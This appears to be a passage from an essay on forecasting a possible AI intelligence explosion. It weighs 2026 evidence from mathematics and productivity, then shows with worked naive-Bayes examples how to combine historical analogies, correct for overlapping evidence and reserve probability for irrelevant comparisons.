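By the end of 2026, AI had achieved results in mathematics that would have astonished most people who wrote about AI in 2017. One was GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes another, an internal OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed four-dimensional spaces that match an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, and a proof-checking program verified the main result.

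Some of this work still involved people. For example, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents when they proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. But Chollet's expectation that an AI with a superhuman brain would achieve about as much as a clever person already looks too low for mathematics, even though these systems are not yet superintelligent.

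The economy looks much more ordinary. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. These gains come from spending prompted by AI, not from the work that AI does. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

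A mathematical proof needs no factory, customer or permit, and a computer can check it. Most paid work depends on other people and on physical things, and even proven methods can spread slowly, as they did among the textile firms around Mumbai. This supports Hanson's and Chollet's emphasis on bottlenecks. It is also still early, since the productivity figures stop in September. Theorems are not usually sold, so even a great proof adds almost nothing to measured output.

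The figures are consistent with Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would have little effect on total output before it could overpower humanity. Christiano expected economic growth to speed up well before that point, which hasn't happened so far. He could still be right, because he forecast the order of events and not their dates.

### Predictions about a level that AI hasn't reached

No sudden leap to superintelligence has occurred in the 18 years since the debate began, but this is only weak evidence against a future one. Yudkowsky said at the time that nobody knew which decade machine intelligence would arrive in. Suppose a reader in 2008 gave a 50% chance to such a leap within a hundred years, with every year equally likely if it came. Eighteen years without one should lower that figure only to about 45%.

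The figure should fall further if the leap ought to have come at a level of ability that AI has already passed. But Yudkowsky's main argument was about a system that improves itself, and Anthropic says that AI can't yet design and build its own successor without people. Smooth progress up to that point would be compatible with either a leap after it or no leap at all, so Yudkowsky can't claim the lack of an explosion as support.

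Fast progress up to human ability doesn't show that progress beyond it will also be fast. Language models could learn from human writing, but there are no texts by more capable writers for them to learn from next. AlphaGo Zero shows that AI can surpass human ability in a game with exact rules, but not how quickly it would advance in medicine, where results may take years.

Chollet's claim that bottlenecks prevent an explosion hasn't been fully tested either. As long as people choose the projects and judge the results, they are one of the bottlenecks. If progress stays slow after AI systems have taken over those jobs too, that will be much stronger evidence for his claim than anything on record.

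## Combining the comparisons into a forecast

Human learning, firms and science mostly suggest that further gains in intelligence will be hard, while evolution and the recent record of AI suggest that they could be easy. To combine these comparisons into a single probability, a forecaster has to give more weight to those that bear more on AI, and avoid treating those that rely on the same assumptions as independent evidence.

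### The MTAIR module

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is one of the more careful attempts to combine such comparisons into a forecast. It aims to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. One module, "Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence", covers five areas and uses comparisons to estimate how hard it will be to improve AI once it can do almost all economically useful mental work.

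| Area | Example of a claim that would suggest easy gains |
|---|---|
| Human evolution | Intelligence rose quickly among our ancestors without much stronger selection for it |
| The human brain | The cortex has much the same structure throughout |
| Human culture and history | The scientific method suddenly gave people far more control over nature |
| Machine learning | A single simple design, such as GPT-3's, picks up many abilities |
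| The history of AI | General methods that use more computing power have beaten hand-built knowledge |

The module also includes beliefs people hold before looking at any of these areas, such as beliefs about whether minds can be ranked by general intelligence at all. Firms are not a separate area, but the part on culture includes the argument that organisations waste much of their members' intelligence because people communicate slowly.

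The module has four outputs:

- how hard each further gain is at about the human level;
- whether gains beyond that level get steeply harder, which the project defines as exponentially or faster;
- whether intelligence has a practical ceiling not far above ours;
- whether progress depends mainly on how intelligent the existing systems are, or on something outside them, such as the wait for experiments.

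All four concern the input question. Other parts of the model use them to estimate how suddenly AI would improve.

The module's most useful idea is to separate doubt about whether a claim is true from doubt about how much it bears on AI. For example, biologists can largely settle whether intelligence rose quickly among our ancestors, but the relevance of this to AI is much less certain.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% that gains in intelligence are easy. She thinks a quick rise among our ancestors had a 60% chance of happening if gains are easy and a 30% chance if they are hard. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If she is certain that the rise happened, she should raise her 50% to 67%. If she is only 90% sure that it happened, she should raise it to 64%. But if she is certain that it happened and thinks it had a 50% chance even if gains are hard, she should raise it only to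 55%. In this example, doubt about whether the rise is evidence of easy gains affects her forecast much more than doubt about whether it happened.

### A worked example

For its first two outputs, the module combines the claims using a method called naive Bayes. The forecaster starts with the odds that gains are easy rather than hard, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each comparison. This ratio is how many times more probable the past record is if gains are easy than if they are hard. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of easy gains, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

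Here, "easy" means that the growth exponent is above 1, so each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last on the forecaster's chosen scale. She starts at even odds on "easy" and multiplies them by five invented likelihood ratios.

| Comparison | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability that gains are easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 | 50% |
| Individuals | 0.8 | 0.80 | 44% |
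| Organisations | 0.7 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Science | 0.6 | 0.34 | 25% |
| Evolution | 2.5 | 0.84 | 46% |
| The AI record | 3 | 2.52 | 72% |

She converts odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, so 2.52 becomes 2.52/3.52, or 72%. The order of the comparisons doesn't affect the result.

### When comparisons share an assumption

The method is "naive" because it assumes that the comparisons are independent once we know whether gains are easy or hard. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains this assumption with medical tests. For a rare disease, one positive result is very weak evidence, but enough repetitions give a firm diagnosis if the results are independent given whether the patient has the disease. If the false positives come from a harmless protein in the patient's blood, however, a hundred repetitions would all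 give the same wrong answer.

In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) use the example of two newspapers that print the same wire report. A reader who treats them as two sources counts one report twice. Their model uses 206 indicators to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious, and they accept that its assumption of independence is unrealistic.

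*Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (Langley and Sage, 2013) shows how double counting affects naive Bayes. If a second feature merely repeats the first, the method squares the first one's contribution, which gives it twice the influence of any other. In the paper's example, a program has to learn to answer "A" if at least two of three features are present. Naive Bayes learns this easily, but with a copy of one feature added, it gets one of the eight possible combinations wrong, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

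Suppose that evolution and the AI record both favour easy gains only if a simple design keeps improving as it gets bigger. On that view, our ancestors became more intelligent mainly because their brains grew, and language models mainly because companies made them larger. The two comparisons are then closer to one piece of evidence than to two. A rough correction is to take the square root of each ratio, which halves its weight on a logarithmic scale. The ratio for evolution falls from 2.5 to 1.58, and the one for the AI record from 3 to 1.73. The final odds fall from 2.52 to 0.92, and the probability that gains are easy falls from 72% to 48%.

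Refining any one number would make much less difference. If the forecaster studied fossils for another year and changed the ratio for evolution from 2.5 to 2.7, her 72% would become 73%. To reach 48% by changing the AI record alone, she would have to cut its ratio from 3 to 1.1, which would mean treating the whole record as almost worthless evidence. She should therefore spend less time adjusting the ratios and more time working out what assumption the comparisons share and whether it is true.

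The module has this problem too. A uniform cortex, the many abilities of GPT-3 and the success of general methods in AI all suggest the same thing, that a simple design can achieve a lot, but naive Bayes counts them as three separate reasons to expect easy gains.

Overlap between comparisons can weaken the evidence on the other side too. Individuals, organisations and science all relied on human minds to improve, and nobody could copy or redesign those minds. If that shared limit explains most of why they improved slowly, the three comparisons should count as one, and each ratio should get a third of its weight. This would raise their combined ratio from 0.34 to 0.70.

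| Which comparisons overlap | Final odds | Probability that gains are easy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | 72% |
| Evolution and the AI record | 0.92 | 48% |
| Individuals, organisations and science | 5.2 | 84% |
| Both groups | 1.9 | 66% |

The five ratios are the same in every row. A forecaster who looks for overlap only among the comparisons she dislikes can get almost any answer between 48% and 84%.

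Halving the weights treats the overlap as complete, which it seldom is. If evolution and the AI record each kept three-quarters of their weight, the answer would be 60%. A more exact method is to estimate how much more likely each new record is if gains are easy than if they are not, given the records already counted. After counting evolution, the forecaster might give the AI record a ratio of only 1.2, which would leave her at 50%.

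Computer scientists can deal with overlap automatically. *Boosting the Discriminant Power of Naive Bayes* (2022) describes methods that give each feature its own weight. Langley and Sage's program instead adds features one at a time and leaves out any that make its answers worse. In tests on congressional votes, mushrooms and chess endgames, where ordinary naive Bayes did badly, selecting features this way improved accuracy. But both methods need many examples with known answers. Forecasters have no set of past superintelligences to learn from, so they have to judge the overlap by argument.

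The good reputation of naive Bayes shouldn't reassure her much either. *Locally Weighted Naive Bayes* (2012) reports that the method often classifies things correctly even when features overlap, but that its probabilities become less accurate. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the chance of rapid gains is 55% or 95%, though it may not matter for a spam filter, which only has to decide whether a message is more likely to be spam than not.

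### The chance that no comparison applies

These calculations all assume that at least some of the comparisons are relevant. To allow for the chance that none are, the forecaster can take a weighted average of her forecast with the comparisons and her forecast without them. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that no past case bears on superintelligence, in which case she would return to her starting figure of 50%. Her forecast becomes 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 50%, or 66.5%.

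This step averages the answers instead of multiplying ratios because either the comparisons apply or they don't. Shiller and colleagues similarly work out a probability under each of 13 rival views of consciousness, then average the results, giving more weight to the views that experts find more plausible.

The reserve has its largest effect when the comparisons agree, because more past cases can't remove the doubt about whether past cases apply. Five more comparisons with a ratio of 3 would raise the forecast from 72% to 99.8% without a reserve, but only to 87% with one.

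No formula gives the right size for the reserve. Even Hanson gave his own series of growth jumps at least a one-in-four chance of not continuing, so a reserve of a few per cent is probably too small. The fallback figure should come from reasoning that doesn't use the comparisons. If the forecaster has nothing better, she can use her starting point, but she should say so, because that choice strongly affects the answer when the reserve is large.

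### Two forecasts instead of one

The 72% applies only to the input question. For the output question, the forecaster needs a second calculation with its own ratios. Evolution can appear in both calculations, but the first uses how quickly brains improved, and the second uses what people achieved with them.

She can then link the two. Suppose she puts the chance of easy gains at 60%. She also thinks that, if someone builds a superintelligence, the chance that the world economy doubles within the next four years is 50% if gains are easy and 30% if they are hard. Her overall chance of a doubling, given a superintelligence, is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30%, or 42%. A colleague who puts the chance of easy gains at only 20%, and the chance of a doubling at 50% if gains are easy and 40% if they are hard, also arrives at 42%. If they published only that number, readers couldn't tell that they disagree about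 how AI research will go.

Sarma and colleagues give a similar warning in their 2026 review of methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey the review cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

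### Advice from the 2026 review

Sarma and colleagues mostly discuss surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and they consider historical analogies of limited value. But anyone who combines those methods faces the same problems as someone who combines past cases. They recommend working out what each forecaster believes about how technology changes, rather than averaging all the forecasts as if each were an independent data point. They sort most forecasters into three groups. One group expects today's methods to reach AGI as companies make their systems larger. Another thinks AGI will also require new ideas. The third doubts that AGI would change the economy quickly, whenever it comes.

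The review finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, relative to skilled general forecasters. Weighting forecasters by past accuracy helps with short-term questions, but nobody has yet worked out how to extend those weights to questions decades ahead. Forecasting skill in one field also may not carry over to another. In a comparison of forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, a group of superforecasters underestimated progress by more than anyone else.

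The review is less consistent about whether agreement between methods is reassuring. It treats the general shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because several independent methods show it. But it also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their apparent agreement may reflect shared blind spots. The warning deserves more weight, because part of the agreement between survey respondents and prediction-market traders comes from both groups changing their minds when a striking new model comes out.

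The review's main practical advice is to combine several imperfect signals and to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as military planners do when they plan for a war without agreeing on its odds. The exact probability then matters less, because a government that would prepare for rapid gains at 72% should probably also prepare at 48%. But it still needs rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each scenario.

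### Common errors

- *Counting one fact twice.* The sign is that two of the ratios would have to change if a single fact turned out to be false. Estimates of how quickly AI research gets harder, for example, can go under science or under the AI record, but not under both. The starting odds can hide the same mistake. Someone whose 50% reflects years of following AI news has already used much of the AI record.
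- *Choosing the class after the answer.* A forecaster may find reasons to discount a case only after seeing that it lowers her total, or keep adding cases until she likes the result. She can guard against this by writing down every ratio, and every suspected overlap, before she multiplies anything.
- *Giving a point where a range is due.* Watch for a precise date or percentage with no mention of what other reasonable assumptions would give. Hanson's growth data are compatible with doubling times from weeks to years, so a forecast of "about a month" leaves out most of the uncertainty.
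- *Piling up weak evidence.* Ten comparisons with a ratio of 1.3 turn even odds into 93%, though none of them would persuade anyone alone. That is correct if all ten are independent. If they are ten versions of one argument, the right answer is about 57%.
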